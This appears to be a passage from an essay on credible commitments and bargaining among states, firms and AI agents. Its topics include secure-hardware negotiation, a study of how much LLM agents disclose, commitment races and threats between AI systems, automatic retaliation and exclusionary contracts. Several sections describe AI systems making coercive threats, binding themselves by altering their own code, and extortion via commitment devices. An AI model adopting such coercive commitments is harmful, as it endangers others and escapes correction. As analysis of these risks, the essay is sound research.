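| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

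An even split suits both sides as long as each has a chance of winning between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, they can still agree on an unequal split, but the leader's share grows as its chance of winning rises.

According to the essay, waiting reduces the expected gain whatever the current odds. Suppose one side has a 0.9 chance of winning, and news next month is equally likely to move this to 0.99 or 0.81, so the average is still 0.9. The surplus left to bargain over is 6,016 today. It would fall to 879 at 0.99 or rise to about 8,256 at 0.81, an average of 4,568. The average is lower than today's surplus because bad news for the weaker side removes more than good news adds.

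The leader may still prefer to wait. If the two sides always divided the surplus equally, signing today would be worth about 7,000 units to the leader and waiting about 7,500, even after allowing for the risk. For the weaker side, signing today would be worth about 3,000 and waiting only about 1,350. The weaker side could therefore offer the leader 8,000 today and keep 2,000, leaving both better off than if they waited.

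### How much the gain depends on the assumptions

These figures require both sides to be risk-averse, to agree on the odds and to expect that something will enforce the deal.

Most of the gain comes from risk aversion. A side that valued every unit equally would see an even chance of 10,000 as worth about 5,000, so an even split would offer it nothing. With a milder form of risk aversion, in which utility rises with the square root of resources, the gamble is worth about 2,550. The split is then about twice as good, not fifty times. (Risk-neutral states can still gain if the contest itself is destructive, as in the war between A and B, where the whole benefit of the agreement came from the 20 that fighting would have cost.)

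Leaders may also care about being ahead of their rival. Suppose a leader's satisfaction rises with each tenfold increase in the state's own resources and falls half as much with each tenfold increase in the rival's. An even split then makes both sides better off only if each side's chance of winning is between about 0.36 and 0.64. If the rival's resources matter just as much as the state's own, no split can make both better off, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. The deal is therefore more promising between governments that mainly fear losing than between governments that want to dominate.

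Overconfidence is less likely to prevent a deal when both sides are very risk-averse. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.9, each wants at least 3,981 of the 10,000 units, so an even split still satisfies both. At 0.95, each wants at least 6,310, and no split can satisfy both. With square-root utility, which implies milder risk aversion, an even split fails once each side puts its own chance above about 0.70.

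Leaders were this overconfident before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of victory added up to more than 1, according to Fearon. Russia refused to compromise despite repeated Japanese offers, largely because its leaders believed that Japan wouldn't dare to attack. Japan knew much more about its own army than Russia did, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement, and explaining the plan of attack could have ruined it. A commitment device would not have helped, because Russia saw no need for a deal, but a way for Japan to prove its military strength without revealing its plans might have. Fearon adds that he knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances because an opponent refused to back down.

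Enforcement is the hardest condition to meet. Under an even split, the side that would have won could get another 5,000 units by breaking the deal. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the essay, objects that powerful parties have often broken their earlier deals.

The essay replies in part that a deal can be worth making even if it might fail. That is true if failure only returns both sides to the original gamble. But a state that had disarmed under the deal could be left with 1 unit. With logarithmic utility and even odds, a state facing that risk should sign only if it thinks the deal has more than about a 54 percent chance of holding. Nobody knows whether an enforcing AI or a jointly built army would be that reliable, since nobody has built one.

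### Deals over wealth and moral questions

The essay also considers deals between individuals who don't know how rich society will become. Suppose there is an even chance that AI makes society very rich. Annie and Bob will each have 100 if it does and 10 if it doesn't. Annie is risk-neutral, so her prospects are worth 55 to her. Bob has logarithmic utility, so the same prospects are worth about 32 to him. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 in the rich case, and Annie agrees to pay him 8 in the poor case. The deal raises the value of Annie's prospects to 66 and of Bob's to about 35.5.

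This is ordinary insurance, but the contract may be hard to write. If governments auction new resources, such as rights to sunlight in space, people could stake their present wealth and use the winnings to bid. If governments give the resources to citizens instead, present wealth might be a small fraction of what people later own, and people would have to commit future income to make a large deal. Courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce the transfer of income from a contract that doesn't yet exist. Annie also takes a serious risk, since the deal leaves her with only 2 if society stays poor.

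People could also trade over moral questions that they expect later research to settle. Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain moral theory is true, in which case each unit of resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources the same either way. Each will have 50 units whatever the answer. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his if the theory proves true, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben can then expect 50.4 units on average, up from 50. Ava nearly doubles the good she expects to do, from 545 to about 1,040.

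Ava can at most roughly double her impact, because Ben has no more to sell. In a large market she could bet everything she has on the theory, but that would still multiply her impact only about tenfold, because the odds are one in ten. This limit holds even if she thinks the stakes are a million times higher. The deal also requires an arbitrator whom both sides trust to decide whether the theory is true.

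### Sharing the benefits of AI

The two leading nations in *Law-Following AI 3* could agree not to race to build AGI and to share the economic benefits, much as the two AI companies consider splitting their profits.

Such a deal can help even if neither side is risk-averse. Suppose the winner of a race gets 100, but haste creates a 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. If each side is equally likely to win, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40. If cooperation reduces the chance of disaster to 5 percent, an equal split gives each an expected 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. The whole gain comes from the lower risk, because an equal split with a 20 percent chance of disaster would also give each side an expected 40.

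Once AGI exists, however, the nation that controls it is in B's position in the trust game, and its partner has already slowed down and can't reverse that. A promise to share future profits therefore helps prevent a race only if both nations believe it before either has any profits to share.

### Showing an invention without giving it away

Present technology is closer to solving a smaller problem of the same kind. An inventor has to describe an idea before an investor will pay for it, but an investor who has heard the idea can use it without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this paradox in the 1960s. Patents and non-disclosure agreements help, but someone has to detect the theft and prove it in court.

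Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose sending two AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that is meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. A deal would go like this:

1. The investor gives an agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives another agent the idea.
2. Inside the secure hardware, the inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the two agents bargain over a price.
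3. If both accept, the program releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, the program deletes the idea and the whole conversation.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If the investor could steal it, the inventor would reveal nothing and end up with 40, and the investor would get nothing. In the model, the agents divide the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30.

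The investor's agent can promise to forget what it has learned, which a human buyer can't do because people cannot forget on demand. *Conditional Recall* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary pill that erases what a buyer has learned, and treats the pill as a commitment device.

Stephenson and colleagues recognise that secure hardware can fail, so they suggest dividing the secret among several providers who would have to conspire to steal it. In their model, the value the hardware can protect depends on the chance of detection and the penalty. If a single provider had a 50 percent chance of being caught and losing $10 million, it could safely be trusted with a secret worth up to $10 million. If three such providers had to conspire, and the chances of catching each were independent, the limit would rise to $210 million. An inventor with a more valuable idea would reveal only part of it.

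The agents can also make mistakes, such as offering too much. The budget limits the investor's loss, and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low. Stephenson and colleagues calculate that both sides still gain if the errors are moderate.

The hardware is a more serious weakness. In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from secure environments made by Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek, they could also obtain keys that undermine Nvidia's protections for AI chips. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack but announces no fix, because the company doesn't design the product to resist physical attacks. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so an inventor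 would be unwise to use one in the investor's building.

Today's agents may also fail to use the protection they have. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer an investor's question about an invention, 2,000 times in all. Another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average was 0.30 when the researchers told the agent it was not in secure hardware and 0.45 when they claimed it was. Adding a successful security check raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed check reduced it to 0.09.

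All ten models revealed less after a failed check, but their responses to a successful one varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o and two other models revealed less than they had on the bare claim. Agents that stay silent in a secure room lose the benefit of its security, though the checks in this experiment were simulated, so suspicion was reasonable. In an earlier test with the board game Diplomacy, AI players who could negotiate in such a protected setting formed fewer and weaker alliances than those who negotiated normally. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the players failed to recognise the protection.

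More disclosure doesn't always help. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes Project Deal, in which about seventy Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them. The paper points out that information can benefit one agent without improving the overall result, since the agent may use it to demand better terms. For instance, an inventor whose agent learns the investor's maximum budget might hold out for all of it and lose the deal.

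### Whose gains count

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* argues that such deals should be allowed because everyone involved expects to benefit and "nobody else is hurt". The calculations above count only the effects on the parties. They also treat each state as a single person, although a government might accept terms that protect its leaders at the expense of its citizens.

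Outsiders can benefit too. Neighbouring countries gain when two great powers avoid a war, and Ava's deal helps everyone who shares her moral views. According to the essay, a future divided between two powers would also be more diverse than one ruled by a single winner, and would leave more room for comparison and trade between different systems. But a bargain between Russia and Austria-Hungary in 1914 would have been partly about influence in the Balkans, and the people living there would have had no say in it.

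Whether a power-sharing deal hurts outsiders depends on what would have happened without it. The essay assumes that one side would otherwise have taken nearly everything, in which case outsiders had little to lose. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that neither power wins, leaving each with 3,000 units and the rest of the world with 4,000. Otherwise, one of the two powers, with equal probability, takes everything. With logarithmic utility, each power values its prospects at only about 550 units, so both would sign a deal that gives them 5,000 each. The rest of the world would get nothing under the deal, compared with an average of 2,000 units without it.

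## Threats and the race to commit first

A device that makes promises credible can make threats credible too. Suppose North demands 20 from South and threatens to destroy a power station worth 40 to South. The attack would cost North 5 and bring it nothing, so South can refuse and expect North to back down. But North could deposit 6 with a third party and agree to forfeit it if South refuses and North doesn't attack. Backing down would then cost North 6 and attacking only 5, so South has good reason to pay.

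This is extortion. North's deposit only moves 20 from South to North, whereas B's deposit in the trust game turned 10 into 30. A threat that works also costs less than a promise. B has to hand over 15 to keep its promise, but North pays nothing if South gives in, even if it threatens ten power stations. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that AI systems able to verify each other's decision procedures might find aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

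### The game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Two states that claim the same territory are in a similar position. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B yields | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A holds out | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

Each player wants to hold out if the other yields, and to yield if the other holds out. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomising, each with one player yielding and the other holding out. The players disagree about which is better. In a third equilibrium, each player yields with probability 11/13, or about 85 percent. Both then hold out in about 2.4 percent of games, and each player's average payoff is about 1.85.

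If A visibly throws its steering wheel out of the window, B can only choose between 1 and −10, so B yields and A gets 4. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, each gets −10.

Suppose A must decide whether to commit before it can find out whether B has. Committing gives A a payoff of −10 if B has committed and 4 if it hasn't. Waiting gives A 1 if B has committed and 2 if it hasn't. A does better by committing if it thinks the chance that B has committed is below 2/13, or about 15 percent. If B faces the same payoffs and each side thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other has committed, both will commit and collide.

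### Why parties might commit too early

Daniel Kokotajlo turned this into a general argument in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He starts with what he calls consequentialists, parties that choose only by the expected consequences of the options they now have. Such a party will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat, however unfairly the threat arose. Concern for reputation restrains both tendencies. For example, a child who hands over lunch money once invites more bullying. But Kokotajlo thinks reputation can be too weak a restraint when the stakes are high enough.

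The next premise is that the party that commits first can largely control what the other does. A party commits first, in this sense, if the other side learns of the commitment before making its own choice. Even if A commits earlier, it gains nothing if B binds itself before learning of A's commitment.

Both sides would benefit from learning more about the world and each other before they commit, but each would also gain by committing first. Kokotajlo accepts that they would weigh these motives, but argues that they would still commit much sooner than is good for them. In Chicken, the risk of collision gives them a reason to wait, because committing blindly stops being worthwhile once the other side seems more than 15 percent likely to have done the same. Parties that judge this risk correctly would therefore not all rush to commit, though overconfident ones might. Even a 2.4 percent chance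 of collision is high if a collision means war.

Parties that don't know about each other's commitments may make incompatible ones. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but have different ideas of what bullying is. Suppose they must divide 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has bound itself to the second rule and B to the first, they demand 117 between them. Both rules are respectable definitions of fairness, but each system sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

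One objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo replies that they sometimes do, especially where there is no higher authority, and that AI could make such threats easier to carry out. A person can't become resolute for life at will, but an AI system might be able to do so by altering its own code. Some systems might also be harder to retaliate against. He isn't certain that the problem is big, and nobody has observed a race to commit first between advanced AI systems.

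### Ways out of the race

A conditional commitment solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, so A might try one here, committing to hold out unless it finds that B has irrevocably bound itself to hold out. A then avoids the collision in which both hold out, but B can get a payoff of 4 by binding itself.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, describes this difficulty in a 2026 research agenda. In its example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, and because verification takes time, neither sees the other's commitment until it has made its own. Each could have promised to drop its demand if the two conflicted, but it might have feared that the other would see the promise and demand more.

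Programs that can read each other may also fail to coordinate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, and the second slot is worth the reverse. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. Suppose each person expects the other's program to give way only to a program that never gives way. Each then submits a program that never gives way, and they don't meet.

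Refusing to give in removes B's reason to threaten A only if B knows, before it commits, that A never yields. If B has already bound itself because it expected A to yield, both lose 10 when A refuses.

A could refuse to yield to a committed opponent only some of the time, say one time in six. B would then average about 1.67 by committing, less than the 2 it would get if both yielded. Any refusal rate above one in seven is enough to make committing the worse option for B. If B commits anyway, the two collide only one time in six. But once B has committed, A would rather yield for certain, so A needs a device that makes the random choice for it and that B can inspect before committing.

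If B can't see A's commitment at all, A should wait, because an unseen commitment can't make B yield. If A expects B to yield anyway, A can hold out without binding itself and keep the option of swerving. This weakens the case for racing to commit while the aims of AI systems remain hard to verify. The incentive could return as inspection improves, because B might become able to read an existing commitment just before choosing, and A could then gain from having made it early.

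A public register could help by making commitments binding only after a delay, so that both sides notice a conflict while they can still withdraw. That would keep them from unknowingly binding themselves to conflicting commitments, but each side might still refuse to withdraw first.

### Retaliation without a leader's order

Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat that a government may have little reason to carry out, because once its own country has been destroyed, it gains nothing by destroying the attacker's cities. A machine that retaliates automatically would remove doubt about whether the threat would be carried out, but it would also remove any chance to reconsider.

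The Soviet Union built something close to such a machine, called Perimeter and often known as "Dead Hand". Much of what outsiders know about it comes from people who worked on Soviet nuclear forces, especially the retired colonel Valery Yarynich. The journalist David Hoffman drew on their accounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009). These accounts describe command rockets that would fly over the country after an attack and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. The military tested such a rocket in 1984, and the system entered service soon afterwards.

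According to these accounts, the leadership would activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the leadership no longer responded, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch the command rockets. In the legend, there is no crew, and a computer would end the world by itself. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. Outsiders don't know how much discretion the crew had. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but its present design is secret, so claims that it now runs without people are unconfirmed.

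The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which undermined its value as a threat. But Yarynich thought the system had another benefit, because leaders who trusted it could wait when a warning was uncertain instead of launching at once to avoid losing the chance to retaliate.

An automatic retaliation system that uses AI might respond in proportion to the attack. If a state's only automatic response is all-out war, its rival can safely seize a border village, because no sensible government would set the system to respond to so small an attack. A system that instead destroyed equipment worth slightly more than the village would deter the seizure without risking all-out war.

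An AI system might also give fewer false alarms by comparing more kinds of evidence. Suppose three independent sensors each give a false alarm one day in a hundred. A system that requires all three to agree would give a false alarm about once in 2,700 years. But the sensors might share a fault, or an attacker could send them all the same false data.

AI would also bring new kinds of error. It might blame the wrong country or misjudge a situation its designers never imagined. Two such systems could react to each other faster than anyone could intervene. As with the drone AI, a rival that inspects the system may learn how to defeat it, here by staying just below the threshold or framing someone else.

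### Why the order of contracts matters

Private parties already have a modest device of this kind, the smart contract. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. It can hold money and pay it out by rules that anyone can inspect.

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models games in which players can deploy such contracts. It represents a game as a tree whose branches are the possible moves. A player that deploys a contract visibly cuts off some of its own later branches, and the other players choose their moves in the tree that remains.

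Suppose B can either pay A one unit or refuse, and after a refusal A can either do nothing or ruin them both. Without a contract, A would do nothing, so B refuses. If A deploys a contract that removes the option of doing nothing, B pays.

B could defend itself with a contract that makes payment impossible. This works if B deploys first, because A can then gain nothing by threatening ruin. But if A deploys first, A can write its contract to trigger ruin if B later blocks payment. B then does best to not deploy such a contract and to pay.

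Deploying first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always deploy an empty contract that commits it to nothing. The model assumes that players foresee every consequence and know the order of deployment, which rules out the accidental collisions Kokotajlo fears. On a real blockchain, whoever assembles the next block of transactions can influence the order, so a race to commit might partly become an auction for an early place.

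Predicting the outcome of contracts is also harder than the small example suggests. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast way to compute the outcome when two players have contracts and everyone can see all the moves. They conjecture that a third contract makes the problem hard, and prove that with unlimited contracts it is computationally intractable in general. Parties that deploy many interacting contracts may be unable to work out what they have agreed to.

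Like programs that read each other's code, smart contracts can support cooperation as well as threats. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) applies them mainly to joint investment, where a contract can hold deposits and transfer money automatically. Both threats and promises work best when they involve assets the contract controls, because a blockchain can't seize physical objects such as missiles.

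### Making collisions harmless

Parties that can't agree on who should yield might still agree to make conflict less destructive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that leave nobody worse off, however the parties would otherwise have bargained. They call these changes safe Pareto improvements.

In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a negotiator who decides whether to demand it. By default, both countries raise armies, and war follows if both negotiators demand the desert. The countries could instead tell their negotiators to raise no army, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war.

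| Negotiators' choices | Result with armies | Result without armies | Payoffs the negotiators must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| One demands, the other refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The negotiators see the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. If each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in sixteen. Replacing war with a harmless clash raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't have to know these probabilities, or agree on who deserves the desert, to see that the replacement can't leave either of them worse off.

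The scheme has two demanding requirements. Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's, because a country that disarms alone invites invasion. The negotiators must also really treat the harmless clash as a disaster. If they secretly know it is harmless, they will demand the desert more often.

A surrogate goal applies the idea to threats. South could build an AI negotiator whose goals put slightly more weight on keeping a worthless file than on keeping the power station. An extortionist would then threaten the file instead and win the same concessions. If South refused, the power station would survive. This works only if the extortionist believes that the negotiator will give in as readily as before. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe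 Pareto improvements*.

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether each party would want such a safeguard when it has its own beliefs about what the other will do. Their programs first work out what would happen by default. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. The two stubborn scheduling assistants could then meet in the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player prefers to use a program that is willing to renegotiate to an outcome where the player gets at least its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. That lowest payoff is 1 in the scheduling example, and it would also be 1 in Chicken, instead of −10.

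One assumption is that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The programs must also be able to read each other exactly, which nobody can yet do with a large neural network.

A safety net may also encourage larger demands. If a collision in Chicken is no worse than yielding, a player never loses by holding out and sometimes gets 4. Both sides might then always hold out and get 1 each, whereas they would have averaged 1.85 without the safety net. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects parties to join only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. A can ensure this by making the same demands it would have made if B had not taken part.

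Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use binding payments to keep the incentives in proportion in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. In their version of Chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. One player can also concede, which gives the opponent 8 and the conceding player nothing.

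The players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and binding rules turn their answers into actions. If only one writes "dare", the rules make the other concede and divide the total payoff of 8, so the daring player still gets 5 and the other gets 3. If both write "swerve", each gets 4. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash five times in twelve, for an average of −2 each. Every payoff is half the original one plus 2.5, so neither player has a reason to dare more often than before. The players keep some risk of a crash because removing it would change how they bargain. In randomly generated games, such payments between players made safe improvements substantially more common and larger.

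The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but that early decisions could prevent this. Surrogate goals, for instance, may work only if a party adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. A state that rushes to lock in its demands could therefore lose the best way of limiting the damage if they clash with another party's.

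### When the first settlement stays

These safeguards mostly don't change bargaining power. If A committed first, it still gets 4 and B gets 1. If the same dispute recurs every year for 20 years and A's device keeps working, A gets 80 in total and B gets 20, compared with 40 each if both had yielded every time.

Normally, a country that grows stronger can demand better terms. But if A has bound itself irrevocably, B may not get better terms by growing stronger, because A's system will not back down and conflict would still be worse for B than yielding. A's own government couldn't offer more even if it wanted to. Meanwhile, banks, allies and firms would make plans based on the existing terms, and some would gain an interest in defending them.

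B could still refuse to yield. If one collision would destroy A's device, and both sides would then yield every year, B would lose 11 in the year of the collision, getting −10 instead of 1, and gain 1 in every later year. Refusing would therefore be worthwhile if B expected the dispute to continue for more than 11 further years. A can foresee this, so it has reason to use some of its early gains to build a device that survives collisions. If it succeeds, B gains nothing by refusing, and A keeps the better terms for all the remaining years because it finished its first device a little earlier than B.

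## How binding contracts could entrench economic positions

A company that signs contracts with its customers before a rival appears can keep an early lead without threatening anyone. The company and its customers may be content with these contracts, but they make it harder for the rival to enter the market. Courts and competition authorities limit such contracts today, but some of their methods would work less well if AI systems enforced contracts without their involvement.

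### A penalty that the rival pays

The standard example comes from "Contracts as a Barrier to Entry", a 1987 article by the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* give a simple version. A buyer wants one unit of a good and values it at 1. The incumbent, currently the only seller, can make it for 1/2. A rival may enter later, with a cost equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

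Without a contract, the rival enters if its cost is below 1/2, which happens half the time. Competition then pushes the price down to 1/2, and the buyer gains 1/2. If no rival enters, the incumbent charges 1 and the buyer gains nothing. On average, the buyer and the incumbent each gain 1/4.

Now suppose the incumbent offers a fixed price of 3/4, with a penalty of 1/2 if the buyer switches to someone else. A rival has to charge 1/4 or less to make switching worthwhile, and it has no reason to charge less. The buyer therefore pays 3/4 in total either way and still gains 1/4. The rival enters only if its cost is below 1/4. The incumbent collects the penalty one time in four and earns 1/4 on a sale the other three times, an average of 5/16.

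The table gives each party's average gain in thirty-seconds, so that 8 stands for 1/4.

| | No contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 8 | 8 |
| Incumbent | 8 | 10 |
| Rival | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 19 |

The rival loses 3 and the incumbent gains 2. The remaining 1 is waste, because the contract keeps out rivals with costs between 1/4 and 1/2, who could have made the good more cheaply than the incumbent.

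In his doctoral thesis, *The Role of Contracts in Industrial Organisation Theory* (1986), Bolton describes the penalty as an entry fee. A higher fee brings in more from each rival that enters but deters more rivals from entering, so the buyer and the incumbent set it much as a monopolist sets a price. He also argues that a contract's stated length matters less than the cost of leaving it, since even a twenty-year contract does not bind a customer who can cancel it for free.

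The penalty in the example is 1/2, twice the 1/4 profit the incumbent loses when the buyer leaves. Courts in common-law countries often refuse to enforce penalties far above the likely loss. If a court cut this one to 1/4, the rival could charge up to 1/2, and every rival with a lower cost than the incumbent would enter. The incumbent would earn 1/4 on average, no more than without a contract. But a program that held a deposit from the buyer could pay out the full 1/2 without a court order. The buyer would then have to sue to get the money back, and could recover it only if the incumbent had assets within the court's reach.

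### Buying the way out

A rival could also pay the incumbent to release the buyer. Suppose a rival has a cost of 0.4. It would lose money charging 0.25, but if the incumbent lowers the penalty from 0.5 to 0.3, the rival can charge 0.44. The buyer then pays 0.74 instead of 0.75, the incumbent gets 0.3 instead of the 0.25 it would have earned on a sale, and the rival makes 0.04. All three gain, so they have reason to renegotiate.

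Aghion and Bolton's result depends on the parties being able to commit themselves not to renegotiate, which Bolton calls his strongest assumption. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that the result fails if renegotiation is allowed, but holds again if the model also includes investment by the parties.

An enforcing AI that never lowered the penalty would make the assumption realistic. The incumbent would lose 0.05 by turning away the rival with a cost of 0.4, but it might still want such a system, because a rival who expects a discount will hold out for one. Of the protections outsiders now have, the parties' ability to lower the penalty later is probably the most exposed to AI enforcement, because the parties could give it up without evading any law.

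In Bolton's model, rivals also benefit when the customer knows less than the incumbent about the threat of entry. The incumbent wants the customer to think entry is unlikely, because the customer will then accept a higher price. It can make that claim believable by asking for only a small penalty, which would be expensive if a rival were likely to enter. If tools let the incumbent prove its private forecasts, it would no longer have this reason to keep the penalty small.

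But a harsh penalty can backfire on the parties to the contract, as the economists Moen and Riis point out. A rival usually has to spend money before it can sell anything. If entry in the example costs 2 thirty-seconds, the rival will pay that to gain 4 but not to gain 1, so the contract keeps it out of the market. The incumbent then never collects a penalty and earns 8, the same as without a contract. It would earn more with a lower penalty, even if it could freely enforce a high one.

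### Why customers sign separately

Critics associated with the University of Chicago doubted that a seller could profit from shutting out a rival in this way. A monopoly price costs customers more than it earns the seller, because it also makes them buy less. Suppose it earns the seller 10 from each customer and costs each customer 14. The seller will then lose money if it has to compensate every customer for turning the rival away.

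Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, found a gap in that argument. In their example, a seller has 100 customers, and a rival needs at least 15 of them to produce at a competitive cost. The seller can keep the rival out by getting 86 customers to promise not to buy from it. With the payoffs above, buying 86 signatures at 14 each would cost 1,204, which is more than the 1,000 the monopoly earns. But a customer who expects nearly everyone else to sign loses nothing by signing, since the rival will stay out anyway. If all the customers expect this, the seller can get their signatures without paying.

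Everybody refusing is also an equilibrium, and every customer would prefer it. The seller can try to prevent it by making offers that expire before the customers have talked to each other, or by approaching them one at a time. Suppose 70 have already signed and the seller needs 16 of the remaining 30. Signing those 16 would cost at most 224, and the seller would earn 300 from all 30 if the rival stayed out, so everyone can see that it would pay. Refusing therefore wouldn't bring the rival in, and the next customer has little reason to hold out.

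Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston refined the analysis in 2000, particularly for sellers that can offer customers different terms. Suppose there are three customers and the rival needs two. The seller can pay two of them 14 each and keep 2 of the 30 it earns as a monopolist. The third gets no payment and loses 14. This works even if all three customers understand the scheme.

Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in *Naked Exclusion: Reply*, accepted the improvements and stressed that exclusion is profitable only under limited conditions. One condition is that firms must reach a certain size to compete. This might be true of developers of large AI models, because they have to spread the cost of training over many customers.

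*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) found, in a laboratory version of the game, that letting buyers communicate made exclusion less likely if the seller had to offer everyone the same terms. If the seller could treat buyers differently, communication led it to make more offers designed to divide them.

Smaller fees can have the same effect in markets with many small customers. *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers* (Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser, 2017) modelled a market in which no single buyer can determine whether a rival enters. The incumbent profitably used breakup fees to keep the rival out, however much more efficient the rival was. Banning the fees helped consumers. It also raised total welfare unless the two firms were almost equally efficient.

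AI agents could help either side. Each customer's agent could commit to refusing the contract if at least 14 others made the same commitment, which would guarantee the rival its 15 customers. The seller could reply with a conditional promise of its own, to pay every signatory 15 if fewer than 86 sign. Nobody would then fear being the only one to sign, so refusal by everyone would no longer be an equilibrium, and if everyone signed, the promise would cost nothing. (It could go badly wrong for the seller. If exactly 85 signed, it would owe them 1,275.)

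Competition law can break up such arrangements afterwards. The United Shoe Machinery Corporation controlled 85 percent of the American market for shoe machinery and leased its machines to manufacturers on complicated terms. A judge ruled that the leases violated the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, though Bolton notes that leading antitrust scholars have repeatedly criticised the decision. United Shoe could change its leases. If its machines had shut down automatically in any factory that also used a rival's machines, and the company had no way to reprogram them, an order to change the leases would not have let those factories use both. The court could still have fined the company or made it replace the machines, so AI enforcement would make competition law slower and more expensive to apply, but not useless.

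### Long contracts that do some good

A ban on all such contracts would also prevent useful investments. Suppose a supplier can spend 30 on equipment that will save 50 but is useful for only one customer. Once the equipment is in place, the customer can threaten to leave unless it gets half the savings. The supplier would recover only 25 of its 30, so it would not buy the equipment. A contract that guarantees the supplier 40 of the savings leaves each side 10 better off.

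AI enforcement would strengthen this benefit, especially where courts are slow or corrupt. It would help a small supplier that could never afford to sue a large customer. But the supplier needs to be sure of recovering its costs, and a penalty far above its loss doesn't make that any more certain.

*Exclusive Dealing* (Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Wiley, 2013) reports that scholars have identified more ways in which exclusive contracts can make markets more efficient, and have also modelled special cases, some of them plausible, in which the contracts do harm. *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive* (Gratz and Reisinger, 2011) describes a case in which exclusive contracts lower consumer prices. *Exclusive Contracts, Innovation, and Welfare* extends Aghion and Bolton's model and finds that such contracts generally reduce the entrant's research spending, and that whether they make society better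 or worse off depends on patent protection and the incumbent's own ability to innovate.

A court can decide whether a particular contract harms outsiders. An AI enforcing the contract could do this only if the parties had asked it to consider outsiders' interests, and an incumbent trying to keep out a rival would not ask for that.

### Pricing programs that rivals can read

Sellers can also use commitments to avoid competing with each other. In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2016), the economist Bruno Salcedo considers firms that commit to pricing programs for a short time. Competitors can eventually see these programs, and each firm can replace its own from time to time.

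Suppose two firms, A and B, each earn 2 per day if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. A installs a program that immediately matches B's price. B has read the program and must choose its price for the next two days. The chance that A replaces its program after the first day is *m*.

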